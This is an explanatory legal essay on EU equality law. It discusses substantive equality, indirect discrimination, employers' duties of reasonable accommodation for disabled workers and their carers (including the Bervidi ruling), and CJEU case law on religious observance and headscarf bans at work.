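In 1987 she was criticizing American law, which she said kept courts from considering the circumstances of women as a group. Her criticism applies less fully to the EU ban, since Kalliri could rely on the average heights of women and men. But a claimant must still show a disadvantage compared with others, which can be difficult in jobs done almost entirely by women because there may be few men to compare them with.

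### What substantive equality can mean

All the main versions of substantive equality count against the Greek height limit. They differ over rules that have a better justification. Suppose the police replace the limit with a strength test that closely matches their work, and 80% of men and 40% of women pass.

The most demanding version is equality of results. UN Women's *The challenge for public policy* describes substantive equality as going beyond equal opportunities to ensure equal outcomes. On that view, the strength test is unacceptable because women pass at half the rate of men, however well the test matches the work. The police would have to close the gap, perhaps by setting separate pass marks or reserving places for women. Results are fairly easy to measure, but a low share of women among recruits does not by itself show whether the police kept women out or few women wanted the job.

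Equality of opportunity concerns the conditions under which people compete. Its narrow form requires selection criteria that measure the ability a job needs, so the strength test is acceptable. A broader form also considers what happened before the test. If women have had fewer chances to build strength, the police might have to offer them training while keeping the same pass mark. A court that strikes down a selection rule does not usually order such measures. McCrudden and Prechal place positive duties to promote equality of opportunity under a separate conception of equality, and describe them mainly as duties on public bodies.

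Collins (2003), in *Discrimination, equality and social inclusion*, argues that such notions of equality explain discrimination law poorly because they conflict with one another. He proposes social inclusion as part of an alternative. As *The Way Forward* summarises his argument, society should try to bring particularly disadvantaged groups up to minimum standards. A police force's strength test might then be acceptable if women have other good jobs open to them, but not if most local employers use the same test. The complaint in *YS v NK*, where a retired Austrian man objected to deductions from a large pension, would also carry little weight under this approach. The approach is less useful for addressing inequality above the minimum, such as an all-male board of directors.

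Fredman (2016), in *Substantive equality revisited*, argues against reducing substantive equality to a single formula. Her framework has four dimensions: redressing disadvantage; countering stigma, stereotyping and violence; giving people a voice; and accommodating difference, including through structural change. A court applying it to a strength test for police recruits would ask how much women lose by missing out on police jobs, and whether the test reinforces the idea that women are too weak for them. It would also ask whether women had a say in designing the test, and whether different equipment or working methods would reduce the need for strength.

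The answers may conflict. A lower pass mark for women would bring more of them into the police, but colleagues might then see them as less capable. Fredman's framework reveals such conflicts but does not resolve them, so it is more useful for examining a rule than for predicting whether a court will uphold it. When she applied it to the European Court of Human Rights, she found "glimmers" of substantive equality, mainly in the first three dimensions. Accommodating difference, the dimension closest to a duty to accommodate, remained the most challenging.

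### How well does the label fit?

The strength test would probably be lawful under the EU ban if the police could show that they had no equally effective but less harmful method. So in practice, the ban comes closest to the narrow form of equality of opportunity.

There are still good reasons for the label. In *Key Concepts of EU Equality Law*, a training presentation for lawyers, Xenidis (2021) contrasts the ban's focus on effects and groups with the focus on perpetrators and individuals in direct discrimination. She quotes Tobler's description of the harm as "the application of the same rule to different situations", which Aristotle's instruction about unlike cases forbids. Advocate General Poiares Maduro went further in 2008, saying that the ban obliges employers to accommodate people's needs.

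A rule's effects on a group mainly determine whether it needs a justification. Whether the rule is lawful then usually depends on how well it serves its aim, and that reasoning can rest on formal equality. A strong woman of 1.68 m and a strong man of 1.75 m are alike in the respect that matters for police work, so the police should treat them alike. A strong man of 1.68 m could make the same argument against the Greek height limit, but he could not claim indirect sex discrimination, because the limit did not put men at a particular disadvantage. Formal equality can therefore explain much of what was wrong with the limit, but not why the CJEU required a justification only because of its effect on women.

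The ban can also leave the cause of a disadvantage in place. A court could make Bilka admit part-timers to its pension scheme, but could not make it design the scheme around the family work that led many women to take part-time jobs. Xenidis describes the aim of the ban as dismantling patterns of organisation that reproduce inequality, and removing a single exclusion does this only in part.

Another difficulty with calling the ban substantive equality is that men and women can use it on the same terms. According to the University of Oxford's *A fresh approach to assessing equality in human rights law*, Fredman's framework rests on the principle that the right to equality should respond to disadvantaged people. In *YS v NK*, Kokott proposed a lighter burden of justification that would have brought the law closer to that principle, but the CJEU did not take it up.

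Scholars disagree about the direction of the case law as a whole. De Vos, in *Substantive formal equality in EU non-discrimination law*, describes the law as formal at first but gradually acquiring substantive aims. Panos Kapotas also sees a gradual shift in European equality law "towards more substantive lines". De Vos bases his account on "standout" cases, which are good evidence that the CJEU can reason this way but weaker evidence that it usually does.

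In *Transforming EU Equality Law?*, Xenidis (2019) rejects the view that EU equality law has progressed steadily. She argues that the language of fundamental rights has hidden much continuity with the older aim of building a common market, and that EU institutions have used the vagueness of equality to pursue their own aims. In *The Polysemy of Anti-Discrimination Law* (2021), she adds that the CJEU gives Directive 2000/78 different functions in different cases.

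Her account fits the sex discrimination cases better than one of steady progress. The CJEU examined a police height limit closely in *Kalliri*, but three years later, in *YS v NK*, it gave Austria broad discretion over pensions. Calling the ban substantive equality does not by itself establish how far a rule-maker must go to accommodate a protected difference.

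## What must employers do for disabled workers and for those who care for them?

Disability is the only protected ground for which the EU equality directives expressly require accommodation. Under Article 5 of Directive 2000/78, an employer must make reasonable accommodation for a disabled person by adjusting the work or the workplace, unless the burden would be disproportionate. The CJEU has used Article 5 to decide when employers must offer shorter hours or a different job, and what they must do before dismissing someone. In *Case C‑38/24 Bervidi* (2025), it extended the duty to a worker who was not disabled but cared for her disabled son.

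### What Article 5 requires

The directive does not define disability, so the CJEU had to. In *Chacón Navas* (2006), it required a lasting limitation that results from a physical, mental or psychological impairment and hinders a person's working life. Sickness alone was not enough. Concellón Fernández (2026), in *La prohibición de la discriminación por asociación de los cuidadores de personas*, traces how the definition widened after the EU joined the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. The Convention treats disability as the product of an impairment and the barriers a person meets. The CJEU adopted that approach in *HK Danmark* (2013) and added that a worker may be disabled if the job is difficult for her, even if she can still do it. If a standard desk or an eight-hour day is one of the barriers, an obvious remedy is to change it.

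Article 5 of the directive requires employers to take "appropriate measures", which recital 20 describes as effective and practical ways of adapting the workplace to the disability, such as changes to premises, equipment, working time and the distribution of tasks. According to recital 17, an employer does not have to keep someone who cannot perform the essential functions of the post, but the duty to accommodate still applies. A court must therefore ask whether the person could do the job with suitable adjustments. For example, an accountant who cannot read a screen but works well with screen-reading software can do the job.

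The duty applies "where needed in a particular case". Kalliri relied on the height limit's effect on women in general, but a worker who asks for accommodation needs no statistics about other people. There must, however, be a measure that would help her. *What Reasonable Accommodation at Work is—and is not* (Impellizzieri, 2026) describes accommodation as a process in which employer and worker look for a solution together in good faith. It also notes that in a case against Italy, the CJEU held that a state cannot leave such adjustments to employers' discretion or rely on financial incentives.

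Employers do not have to make accommodations that would impose a "disproportionate burden". Under Recital 21, courts should consider the financial and other costs, the size and resources of the organisation, and the possibility of public funding or other help. Under Article 5, a burden is not disproportionate if the state's disability policy sufficiently remedies it. If a deaf applicant needs equipment costing €6,000 and a public scheme would refund €5,000, the employer's burden is €1,000 plus the time needed to make the change. That could matter to a village bakery but would hardly affect an airline.

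This limit can require more of employers than the ordinary justification test, which rarely makes them accept an alternative that serves their aim less well. Article 5 requires employers to accept some cost and inconvenience, unless the burden is disproportionate.

### How accommodation affects a neutral rule

Article 2(2)(b) of the directive gives employers two possible defences for a neutral rule that puts disabled people at a particular disadvantage. Point (i) is objective justification, which is available for every protected ground. Point (ii) concerns only disability and applies where national law obliges the employer "to take appropriate measures in line with the principles contained in Article 5" to eliminate the disadvantage.

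Article 5 requires every Member State to impose such a duty, so point (ii), read literally, would let an employer escape a finding of indirect discrimination even if it had ignored the duty. The CJEU took a different approach in *DW v Nobel Plastiques Ibérica* (2019). DW worked in a Spanish factory that made plastic tubes, and she had a painful elbow condition. When the company cut jobs, it selected workers with low productivity, high absence rates and little ability to switch between posts, and she met all these criteria. The CJEU held that dismissing a disabled worker on this basis is indirect discrimination unless the employer has already given that worker reasonable accommodation. It left the Spanish court to decide whether DW was disabled in the legal sense and whether the company had done enough for her.

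A worker's output and absences depend partly on her equipment and tasks. If the company had not adjusted these for DW, her low productivity might have reflected that failure. After suitable adjustments, the same figures would be better evidence of what she could do. On this approach, an employer may apply the same criteria to everyone as long as it first addresses the individual's disadvantage. Similarly, in *Thlimmenos*, the ban on accountants with serious convictions could stand but needed an exception.

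### Shorter hours, another job and dismissal

Most of the leading cases on Article 5 concern people who lost their jobs. In *HK Danmark*, two Danish employees could no longer work full-time, one because of back pain and the other because of a whiplash injury. Danish law let employers dismiss staff on only one month's notice after 120 days of paid sick leave within a year. The employers' side argued that "patterns of working time" in recital 20 covered matters such as the pace of work but not a reduction in hours.

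The CJEU disagreed and held that shorter hours can be reasonable accommodation. It noted that after dismissing one of the women, Ms Ring, her housing company immediately advertised a part-time office post of 22 hours a week. Nothing in the file, the Court added, showed that she could not have done that job. The Court also held that an employer may not use the shorter notice period if the worker was absent because the employer had failed to accommodate her.

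A worker who cannot safely do a job even with shorter hours may need a different post. *HR Rail* (2022) concerned a trainee who maintained railway track in Belgium until doctors fitted him with a pacemaker, which the electromagnetic fields near the tracks could disrupt. His employer moved him to a warehouse but later dismissed him because he was permanently unfit for track maintenance. The CJEU held that reassignment to another post can be reasonable accommodation, even for a trainee. There must be at least one vacancy that the worker is capable of filling, as the Court repeated in *Bervidi*, so the employer does not have to create a post.

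National legislation can also prevent an employer from considering such solutions. In *Tartu Vangla* (2021), an Estonian prison dismissed a guard after almost 15 years because his hearing in one ear was below the legal minimum. The rules did not let him use a hearing aid during the test, although guards with poor eyesight could wear glasses for the sight test. The CJEU treated the hearing standard as direct discrimination, so the state had to show a genuine occupational requirement. The Court accepted that guards may need to hear well, but held that the law could not bar him outright without allowing an assessment of whether he could do the job, with accommodation if necessary. In *Kalliri* too, the state had relied on a physical minimum when it could have assessed the person.

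In *Ca Na Negreta* (2024), the CJEU considered a Spanish law that let an employer end a contract automatically once the authorities had declared a worker permanently unable to do his usual job. According to Concellón Fernández, the claimant had an accident at work and then did another job in the same company for almost two years. The company dismissed him eleven days after the authorities recognised his incapacity. Spain argued that it alone was responsible for organising its social security system. The CJEU replied that Spain must still respect EU law when doing so, and that an employer must consider reasonable accommodation, or maintain accommodation it has already made, before ending the contract. The court also objected that Spanish law treated a worker who could no longer do his usual job like one who could do no work at all, or one who had died. The claimant's almost two years in the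 other job were good evidence that he could work.

### One sick-leave limit for everyone

Sick-leave limits raise a similar problem even when they do not mention disability. In *Pauni* (2025), case C-5/24, a court in Ravenna, Italy, asked the CJEU about a rule that gave every worker in a sector the same number of protected sick days each year. Maes (2026), in *Pauni recounts the counting of sick days*, explains that the collective agreement for tourism protected workers from dismissal for 180 days. Workers could then request another 120 unpaid days, but not for chronic illness. Workers with cancer had unlimited protection.

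A disabled worker is more likely than others to be ill and reach the limit, so the CJEU accepted that the rule could put disabled people at a particular disadvantage. But it thought the rule might be justified, because employers have a legitimate interest in having staff who are able and available to work, and because the system protected sick workers by guaranteeing their jobs for a fixed period. The Court therefore allowed the single limit, provided that it does not go beyond what is necessary for its aim or prevent disabled workers from receiving reasonable accommodation.

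After *Pauni*, even a justified sick-leave limit does not release an employer from Article 5. The second condition thus settles a doubt about Article 2(2)(b), where the word "or" between the two defences might suggest that an employer with a good justification for a rule need not accommodate anyone. Maes concludes that the right to accommodation takes precedence over any general justification for dismissing people over sickness absence. An individual can therefore have a right to an adjustment even if the rule remains lawful for everyone else.

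The CJEU also held that the additional 120 days were not in themselves reasonable accommodation, because they were available under a general rule rather than as an individual measure for a disabled worker. Impellizzieri draws the broader conclusion that accommodation should help people to work, whereas extending sick leave merely tolerates their absence. He therefore criticises Italy's Supreme Court of Cassation for listing longer protection, or leaving disability-related absences out of the count, among possible adjustments. In his view, such adjustments would extend the limit only to stop workers from reaching it.

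His argument is persuasive if the employer only waits. He cites a Bologna appeal court that found an employer had not made an accommodation when it tolerated 587 days of absence without considering different tasks or shorter hours. But the CJEU's reason in *Pauni* does not exclude every extension of leave. Suppose a worker needs six more weeks to recover from an operation and will then be able to do her job. An employer that grants her those weeks has taken an individual measure that helps her return to work. Reduced hours, which the CJEU accepted in *HK Danmark*, also partly relieve a worker of the obligation to work.

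The judgment leaves open what an employer must do if it does not know about the disability. The Advocate General had suggested that a national court could require employers to ask, before dismissing someone, whether the absences were related to a disability. The CJEU avoided the issue because the Italian rules would have allowed the dismissal even if the worker had told her employer. Italian courts have gone further and require employers to find out whether a disability caused the absences. This protects people who are reluctant to disclose a condition but may force them to discuss it. According to Impellizzieri, the Ravenna court eventually upheld the dismissal.

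### The station operator who asked for morning shifts

The CJEU decided *Bervidi* (a fictitious case name) in September 2025. The case concerned a woman known as G.L., who supervised an underground station. The Corte di cassazione's *Ordinanza interlocutoria* (2024), which referred the case to the CJEU, names her employer as ATAC, Rome's public transport company. Her son, who had a severe disability and lived with her, had to follow a care programme at a fixed time every afternoon, but station operators worked alternating shifts.

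G.L. repeatedly asked to work permanently from 8:30 to 15:00 and was willing to accept a lower-grade job. The company refused, but provisionally gave her a fixed workplace and a better schedule than her colleagues had. She sued in March 2019. The first court held that only disabled people could rely on the Italian law against disability discrimination. The appeal court accepted that a carer could rely on it, but found no discrimination and considered the provisional arrangements sufficient. The company dismissed her in October 2022 while her further appeal was pending.

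The obvious precedent was *Coleman* (2008). Sharon Coleman, a legal secretary in London, also had a disabled son. She alleged that her employer called her lazy when she asked for time off to care for him, while it let parents of non-disabled children work flexibly. The CJEU held that direct discrimination against a worker because of her child's disability, a form of discrimination by association, is unlawful if she is the child's main carer. (Advocate General Poiares Maduro's remark about accommodating people's needs comes from this case.) But Coleman complained that her employer treated her worse than other parents. G.L. wanted to avoid rotating shifts that her colleagues also worked, so equal treatment would not have helped her.

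The CJEU decided that the ban also covers indirect discrimination by association. Article 2(1) of the directive forbids any direct or indirect discrimination "whatsoever" on the listed grounds, and the Court reasoned that the directive protects people by reference to those grounds rather than only a particular category of person. It made no difference that indirect discrimination can be justified, because a court must decide whether the ban covers association before it considers justification.

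The Court then relied on its judgment in *CHEZ*, about the electricity meters in a mostly Roma district. The woman who brought that case ran a shop there but was not Roma, and the Court had held that she could complain of the same disadvantage as her neighbours. The directive on ethnic origin uses almost the same wording as Directive 2000/78.

The Charter supported the same conclusion, since it forbids "any discrimination" based on disability and protects the rights of children and disabled people. The CJEU also cited *Guberina v. Croatia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights found discrimination against the father of a disabled child. The UN Convention prohibits all forms of disability discrimination, and its monitoring committee considers that this protects people associated with disabled people, such as parents.

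These arguments make it hard to defend limiting carers to claims of direct discrimination, but they are less helpful in showing how a carer proves an indirect disadvantage. Article 2(2)(b) refers to people "having" a particular disability, and G.L. did not have one. In *CHEZ*, the same inaccessible meters affected the shopkeeper and her Roma neighbours, whereas G.L.'s son did not work shifts. The CJEU also did not explain with whom a court should compare G.L., and many parents of non-disabled children find late shifts difficult too. A court would presumably have to ask whether parents of disabled children are less able to arrange care around their work, which seems likely if treatment is available only at a fixed time.

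### Why the employer must also accommodate a carer

The question of accommodation was harder, because *Coleman* had described Article 5 as applying only to disabled people. The article requires employers to enable "a person with a disability" to work or train. Neither G.L. nor her son fitted that description easily, because she had no disability and he was a child.

The CJEU gave two reasons for not following that part of *Coleman*. What Article 5 required for carers had not been at issue in that case, and neither the Charter nor the UN Convention was binding on the EU at the time. Spinoy (2026), in *Bervidi*, notes that scholars had already criticised *Coleman* for falling short of the Convention. She welcomes the change because an adjustment for a parent can be essential to a disabled child's life.

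The Convention's definition of discrimination includes the denial of reasonable accommodation. It defines accommodation as adjustments that let disabled people exercise all their human rights on an equal basis, and does not limit these to adjustments at work. Rantos (2025), in *Conclusioni dell'Avvocato Generale Athanasios Rantos*, therefore advised the CJEU that the employer's adjustments could allow a worker to provide the care a disabled person needs. The Court agreed, and added that the Convention requires states to secure the rights of disabled children and recognises that their families need support to help secure those rights. A parent must therefore be able to provide the care, and her employer must adapt her working conditions.

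In paragraph 74 of the judgment, the CJEU also said that without a duty to accommodate carers, the ban on indirect discrimination against them would lose "an important element of its effectiveness". A transport company needs staff in the morning and the evening, so a court might well find a rotating schedule justified. Without a duty to accommodate, the ban would then apply to G.L. but give her no practical help, even though she only needed the company to exempt her from the rota rather than abolish it for everyone.

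She might have won such an exemption without Article 5, because a rota with one exception may be a less harmful alternative that defeats the employer's justification. But the result would be less certain, because the employer might argue that even a small loss of flexibility made the alternative less effective. Article 5 makes the employer accept that loss unless it is disproportionate. The Court's argument is therefore a strong reason to give carers better protection, but it does not show that the ban would be useless without a duty to accommodate.

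One could also object that such a change should be left to the legislature. The EU's 2019 work-life balance legislation gives carers a right to request flexible working arrangements. Employers must consider a request and give reasons for refusing it, but they do not have to show that granting it would be a disproportionate burden. After *Bervidi*, parents who care for disabled children have a stronger right. Spinoy sees both the judgment and the legislation as recognising that care affects people's access to work. *The Bervidi case* (da Silva Rouxinol, 2026) also examines the judgment together with the future of work-life balance protection. Someone who believes that the legislature deliberately chose a weaker right could see the judgment as bypassing that choice, although the CJEU could answer that it was interpreting a different directive in line with the Convention and the Charter.

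### What the Italian courts did next

The CJEU left it to the Court of Cassation to decide whether permanent morning hours would be a disproportionate burden. The Italian court ruled in April 2026 (no. 9104), seven years after G.L. first sued. D’Angelo (2026) reports in *Accomodamenti ragionevoli e “caregiver”* that the court accepted the CJEU's reasoning but denied that a carer has an absolute right to the exact arrangement she requests. An employer may have to change how it organises work, but not in a way that excessively compromises the business.

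The Court of Cassation nevertheless disagreed with the appeal court about the company's offer, holding that a provisional arrangement was insufficient because the son's disability required a lasting solution. The company also had to prove any organisational obstacles. It had not shown that fixed morning hours would be costly, that staffing levels made it impossible to take her off the rota, or that no other suitable job existed. The court left the remaining questions of fact to the lower courts. Much of the outcome depended on the burden of proof, so an employer with better records of its staffing problems might have defended the same refusal successfully.

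D'Angelo describes two limits on what a worker can demand. The measure must not be disproportionately costly, and it must be reasonable, meaning that it fits into the organisation without significantly disrupting it and takes account of other employees' interests. The only limit Article 5 mentions is a disproportionate burden. Recital 21 counts "other costs" towards that burden, so a court can consider disruption without a second test. But if judges treat reasonableness as a separate limit, employers gain another ground for refusing a request they could afford.

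Other Italian cases show how much the outcome depends on the facts. Esposito, in *La tutela del lavoratore e della lavoratrice caregiver*, examined 116 rulings from 2025 on workers who were also carers. Eight days after the CJEU's judgment, a court in Bari rejected an office manager's complaint about a new schedule with variable hours and night shifts, finding that the employer had proved its organisational needs and already made accommodation. In December, the Naples appeal court regarded an employer's earlier offer of a transfer as reasonable accommodation, but it annulled the carer's dismissal because the employer had not met its duty to look for another post. In Rimini, a judge gave the mother of an autistic son her old shift back after the company had changed it. She had worked from 5 to 11 in the morning for 26 years, according to Corriere Romagna's *Rimini. “Mio figlio è autistico,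 devo assisterlo* (2026).

Concellón Fernández expects national courts to differ over which adjustments are required and when the burden becomes disproportionate. She also asks whether carers other than parents will benefit. The Court of Cassation had asked the CJEU how to define a carer, but the CJEU declined to answer because the Italian court had not explained why it needed a definition to decide the case. The CJEU's ruling refers only to a worker who cares for her own child. According to Esposito, the Court of Cassation used broader language in 2026, extending protection to people who are closely connected to a disabled person and provide the essential part of that person's care. Under that wording, a man who looks after his disabled wife could ask his employer for a morning shift too.

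## How far must employers make room for religious observance?

The duty of reasonable accommodation in Article 5 does not cover religion, although American and Canadian law both require employers to accommodate it. In the EU, an employee who needs Saturdays off or wears a headscarf must rely on the general ban on indirect discrimination, or on freedom of religion. The CJEU first dealt with such a request in 1976, over the date of an exam, and recognised a modest duty to help. In a series of cases since 2017 about Muslim women's headscarves, it has allowed employers to ban them under certain conditions.

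### An exam on a Jewish holiday

In 1975 Vivien Prais, a London solicitor, applied for a job as a legal translator at the Council, the institution in which the Member States' governments meet. On 23 April the Council told her by letter that the written tests would take place on 16 May. That was the first day of Shavuot, a Jewish festival on which her religion did not allow her to travel or write. On 25 April she asked for another date. The Council refused because it wanted all candidates to sit the same tests on the same day.

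Prais wanted the CJEU to rule that EU institutions must ensure that no candidate's religion keeps her out of a competition. *Opinion of Mr advocate-general Warner* (Warner, 1976) records the methods she proposed. An institution could avoid holding tests on the holy days of the main religions. It could also let a candidate sit the same papers on another day, provided she was supervised while the others took theirs, or set her different papers of similar difficulty.

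The Council first argued that it had to ignore religion altogether, because its staff rules require selection "without reference to race, creed or sex". Prais's lawyers replied that treating people alike can also be discrimination when their positions differ. The Council then argued instead that a candidate had to warn it in good time.

The CJEU largely accepted that second argument in *Prais v Council*. It held that a common test date is very important in a competition, but that the authority must balance this against a candidate's interest in a date she can manage. If she tells the authority in good time that her religion rules out certain dates, it must take this into account and "endeavour to avoid such dates", according to the extract in the University of Trier's *European Court of Justice* (2012). The Court described this as an obligation to take reasonable steps, so an authority that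 tries and fails has met it. If the candidate does not give notice in good time, the authority may refuse to move the test. Law and Pluralism's case summary, *Vivien Prais v Council of the European Communities*, notes that a refusal is especially defensible once the other candidates know the date. The Court thought it desirable, but not required, for authorities to find out for themselves which dates cause difficulty.

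Prais lost because the Council had already fixed the date by the time she wrote. She had replied within two days of learning the date, and the application form had not asked about religion. To satisfy the Court's test, she would have had to send the Council a list of Jewish holy days with her application, before she knew there was a problem. Warner acknowledged that a candidate might not know she could do this.

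Early notice matters because an employer can easily avoid a date before anyone has booked a room or a train, but much less easily afterwards. Warner found a similar distinction in British practice. Professional and academic bodies always made other arrangements for observant Jews, whereas the Civil Service Commission tried to avoid difficult dates but never changed one it had fixed. He suggested that this was because a professional exam tests whether each candidate reaches a standard, while a civil service exam ranks candidates for a limited number of posts, which makes direct comparison more important. He also noted that some recruitment tests in Belgium took place on Saturdays and Sundays, and that no authority ever moved them.

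*Prais* concerned the rules for EU staff, 24 years before Directive 2000/78. Under the directive, holding a test on a Saturday would be a neutral practice that disadvantages observant Jews, among others, and an employer would have to justify it. If another day would serve equally well, the employer would struggle to show that a Saturday test was necessary, even if the candidate had not given early notice. The CJEU did not have to decide that point in *Cresco*, its best-known later case on religious holidays. That case concerned an Austrian law that made Good Friday a public holiday only for members of three small churches (McCrea 2019).

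### Why a ban on all religious signs is not direct discrimination

Samira Achbita became a receptionist for the security company G4S in Belgium in 2003. An unwritten rule barred staff from wearing visible signs of their political, philosophical or religious beliefs. In April 2006 she told her managers that she intended to wear a headscarf during working hours. The company put the rule in writing, and in June it dismissed her.

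In *Achbita* (2017), the CJEU held that G4S's dress rule was not direct discrimination, because it covered every sign of belief and required all staff to dress neutrally. That conclusion depends heavily on whom Achbita is compared with. G4S treated her the same as a colleague who wanted to wear a cross or a party badge, but worse than a Christian or an atheist whose convictions do not call for particular clothing and who could therefore obey the rule without giving anything up.

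The CJEU explained its reasoning more fully in *WABE and Müller* (2021), a joint judgment on two German cases. A claimant may compare herself with other believers, not only with people who have no religion. However, because "every person may have a religion or belief", the Court considered that a ban on all signs of belief does not distinguish between workers by religion. It accepted that the ban may cause "particular inconvenience" to people whose faith prescribes certain clothing, but held that this does not affect whether the ban discriminates directly.

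That reasoning is open to doubt. A rule against religious signs explicitly mentions religion, unlike a rule against hats. Everyone has a sexual orientation too, but few people would call a rule forbidding all staff to reveal theirs neutral, because it would mainly burden staff who are not straight but whose colleagues would assume they were. The Court's approach has the advantage that judges need not decide what a religion requires, which the Court says is not its role.

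*LF v SCRL* (2022) concerned a woman who applied in 2018 for an unpaid six-week traineeship with a Belgian company that manages social housing. The interviewers were pleased with her application, but she told them that she would not take off her headscarf. She later offered to wear another kind of head covering, but the company replied that it allowed no caps, hats or scarves. A Belgian court asked the CJEU whether national law could treat religious and philosophical beliefs as separate grounds, which might give religious workers more protection. The CJEU said it could not. Religion and belief are a single ground, and a worker can already compare herself with someone who holds different beliefs. As in *Achbita*, a ban on all signs of belief was not direct discrimination when the company applied it to everyone.

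The result is different if the employer bans only large signs. MJ, a sales assistant and cashier at the German drugstore chain Müller, had worn a headscarf since 2014. In July 2016 the company told her to come to work without "conspicuous, large-sized" signs of her beliefs. The CJEU held that a criterion based on size can be inextricably linked to particular religions, because some require a head covering. The ban may then be direct discrimination, which an employer's wish for neutrality cannot justify.

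This protects Muslim women against a rule that singles them out while their colleagues keep their small crosses. But the company can solve its legal problem by banning the crosses too, and MJ would still have to take off her headscarf. Oddly, a religious duty to cover the head can turn a ban on large signs into direct discrimination but is irrelevant when an employer bans signs of every size. This is because the Court compares how the rule treats different signs and, at this stage, gives no weight to how much wearing one matters to a worker.

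### What a private employer has to prove

A ban on all signs of belief may still be indirect discrimination. The other German employer, WABE, ran day-care centres for about 3,500 children. In March 2018 it forbade employees to wear signs of their beliefs in front of children or parents. IX, a special needs carer, had started wearing a headscarf in early 2016 and was on parental leave when WABE adopted the policy. She came back on 1 June in her headscarf, and the head of the centre suspended her. WABE also made a colleague take off a cross. The Hamburg labour court found that the ban affected almost exclusively Muslim women. The CJEU therefore assumed that the ban treated people differently on a basis indirectly linked to religion, and the dispute was about whether this was justified.

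*Achbita* had made justification fairly easy. The Court treated an employer's wish to look neutral to customers as a legitimate aim, because the Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business. According to Law and Pluralism's *Samira Achbita, Centrum voor Gelijkheid van Kansen en voor Racismebestrijding v G4S*, the company had to pursue its policy consistently and systematically and apply the ban only to workers who interact with customers. It did not have to explain why it wanted to look neutral.

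On the same day, the CJEU set a limit in *Bougnaoui* (2017). Asma Bougnaoui was a design engineer at Micropole, a French IT consultancy. A client objected to her headscarf and asked that there be no veil next time. Micropole dismissed her when she refused to remove it on visits to clients. The Court held that a customer's wish not to deal with a woman in a headscarf is not a genuine and determining occupational requirement, because such a requirement must follow objectively from the work. It left open whether the dismissal was direct or indirect discrimination, because the file did not show whether Micropole had a general neutrality rule. Together, the two judgments gave employers good reason to adopt such a rule before a customer complained.

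*WABE and Müller* made that strategy harder. An employer must now prove a "genuine need" for neutrality, not just a desire for it. A court may consider the rights and legitimate wishes of customers, such as parents who want carers not to display a religion in front of their children. It should give particular weight to evidence that the business, given the nature of its work, would suffer without the policy. Preventing conflict among staff may also be a genuine need, and Müller said that such conflicts had occurred several times. The ban may go no further than the actual scale and severity of the expected harm requires.

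The strictness of this test depends on which customers' wishes are legitimate. One parent may want no religious influence on a three-year-old and another may dislike Muslims, but both will ask the centre for a carer without a headscarf. The CJEU distinguished WABE's case from *Bougnaoui* and from *Feryn*, a 2008 case about an employer that blamed its customers for its ethnic discrimination. It did not explain how a court should tell legitimate wishes from prejudice when both lead to the same request.

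WABE's own principles also weaken its claim that it needed the ban. It followed the city of Hamburg's recommendations for day care, under which children should encounter other religions and learn to respect them. A carer in a headscarf might help with that. WABE could reply that teaching children about religions differs from having someone in authority over them display one all day. Under the CJEU's test, it would have to support that reply with evidence.

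Member States may require more of employers than EU law does. German constitutional law requires an employer to show a sufficiently specific risk, such as disturbances at work or lost income. The CJEU held that Germany may apply this stricter standard because the directive sets only a minimum. The same ban could therefore be lawful in one Member State but not in another.

### Could the worker move to a back office?

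The CJEU came closest to requiring accommodation for religious dress in paragraph 43 of *Achbita*. It told the Belgian court to check whether G4S could have offered Achbita a post without visual contact with customers instead of dismissing her. The Belgian court had to take account of the company's inherent constraints, and G4S did not have to take on "an additional burden".

This requirement is much weaker than the duty to accommodate disabled workers. Suppose a receptionist could move to the company's control room after a course that costs €500. A large security company could hardly call €500 a disproportionate burden if she needed the move because of a disability, but if she needed it because of her headscarf, the company could refuse on the ground that the course is an additional burden. Still, paragraph 43 required an employer with a lawful rule to look for a solution for an individual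 worker, as Article 5 does. The CJEU did not repeat the requirement in its later headscarf judgments, even where the facts raised the issue.

| Case | The worker's situation | What the CJEU said about a post out of customers' sight |
|---|---|---|
| *Achbita* (2017) | Receptionist, dismissed | The national court must check whether the employer could have offered one without an additional burden |
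| *WABE* (2021) | Carer; her employer argued that no such post matched her qualifications | It did not discuss the argument |
| *Müller* (2021) | Cashier; the company had once moved her to a post where she could wear the headscarf | It did not discuss the move, and said that neutrality may extend to contact with colleagues |
| *LF* (2022) | Applicant for a traineeship | It did not discuss the possibility |
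| *OP* (2023) | Municipal lawyer who already worked mainly out of the public's sight | A public body may ban headscarves there too |

*WABE and Müller* cites paragraph 43 of *Achbita* only for its statement that national courts must weigh the interests involved and limit restrictions to what is strictly necessary. The CJEU has not overruled the requirement to look for another post, though one could conclude that it has quietly dropped it. *Public Servants and Signs of Conviction* (Cloots and Vrielink, 2024) still describes the search as a condition that private employers must meet before they dismiss someone. The Court may have left it out of the later cases because their facts differed from those in *Achbita*. IX wanted her employer to remove warnings from her file, and LF had never had a job at the company, so it could not move her to another one.

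The aim of the ban matters more. If a company only wants to look neutral to customers, a job in the back office satisfies both sides. If it wants to prevent religious conflict among its staff, moving the worker to the back office achieves nothing, because the worker will have colleagues there too. An employer can therefore avoid paragraph 43 by choosing a broader aim, although since *WABE and Müller* a private employer has to prove that it genuinely needs that aim.

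The solution also disadvantages the worker. A receptionist who moves to the control room keeps her wages, but she may lose the work she trained for, and she is kept out of public view because of her religion. Under paragraph 43 this counts as a good outcome, and it is better than dismissal.

### A headscarf in the town hall

OP, a lawyer, had worked for the Belgian municipality of Ans since 2016. She managed public contracts and rarely met members of the public. On 8 February 2021 she asked to wear a headscarf at work from 22 February. The municipality refused provisionally, and on 29 March it amended its terms of employment to require "exclusive neutrality", which barred employees from wearing any visible sign of belief, even among colleagues.

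The Liège labour court held that the provisional refusals were direct discrimination, because Ans had tolerated discreet signs of other beliefs. It was less sure about the general rule and, for the time being, allowed OP to wear her headscarf in the back office but not when she met the public or exercised authority. It then asked the CJEU whether a public administration may create "an entirely neutral administrative environment" (quoted in Law & Religion UK's *Headscarves at the ECJ again*, 2023).

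In *OP v Commune d'Ans* (2023), the CJEU held that a public administration may ban all its staff from wearing visible signs of belief, including those who work in the back office. As in the private sector, such a ban is not direct discrimination unless the employer lets other people show their beliefs. On indirect discrimination, the Court gave public bodies considerable discretion. Each Member State, and each body within it, may choose to ban all signs, allow them, or ban them only in contact with the public, depending on its context. Ans still had to apply its policy consistently and limit the ban to what was strictly necessary, but once a court accepts an entirely neutral workplace as the aim, a ban in the back office is necessary almost by definition.

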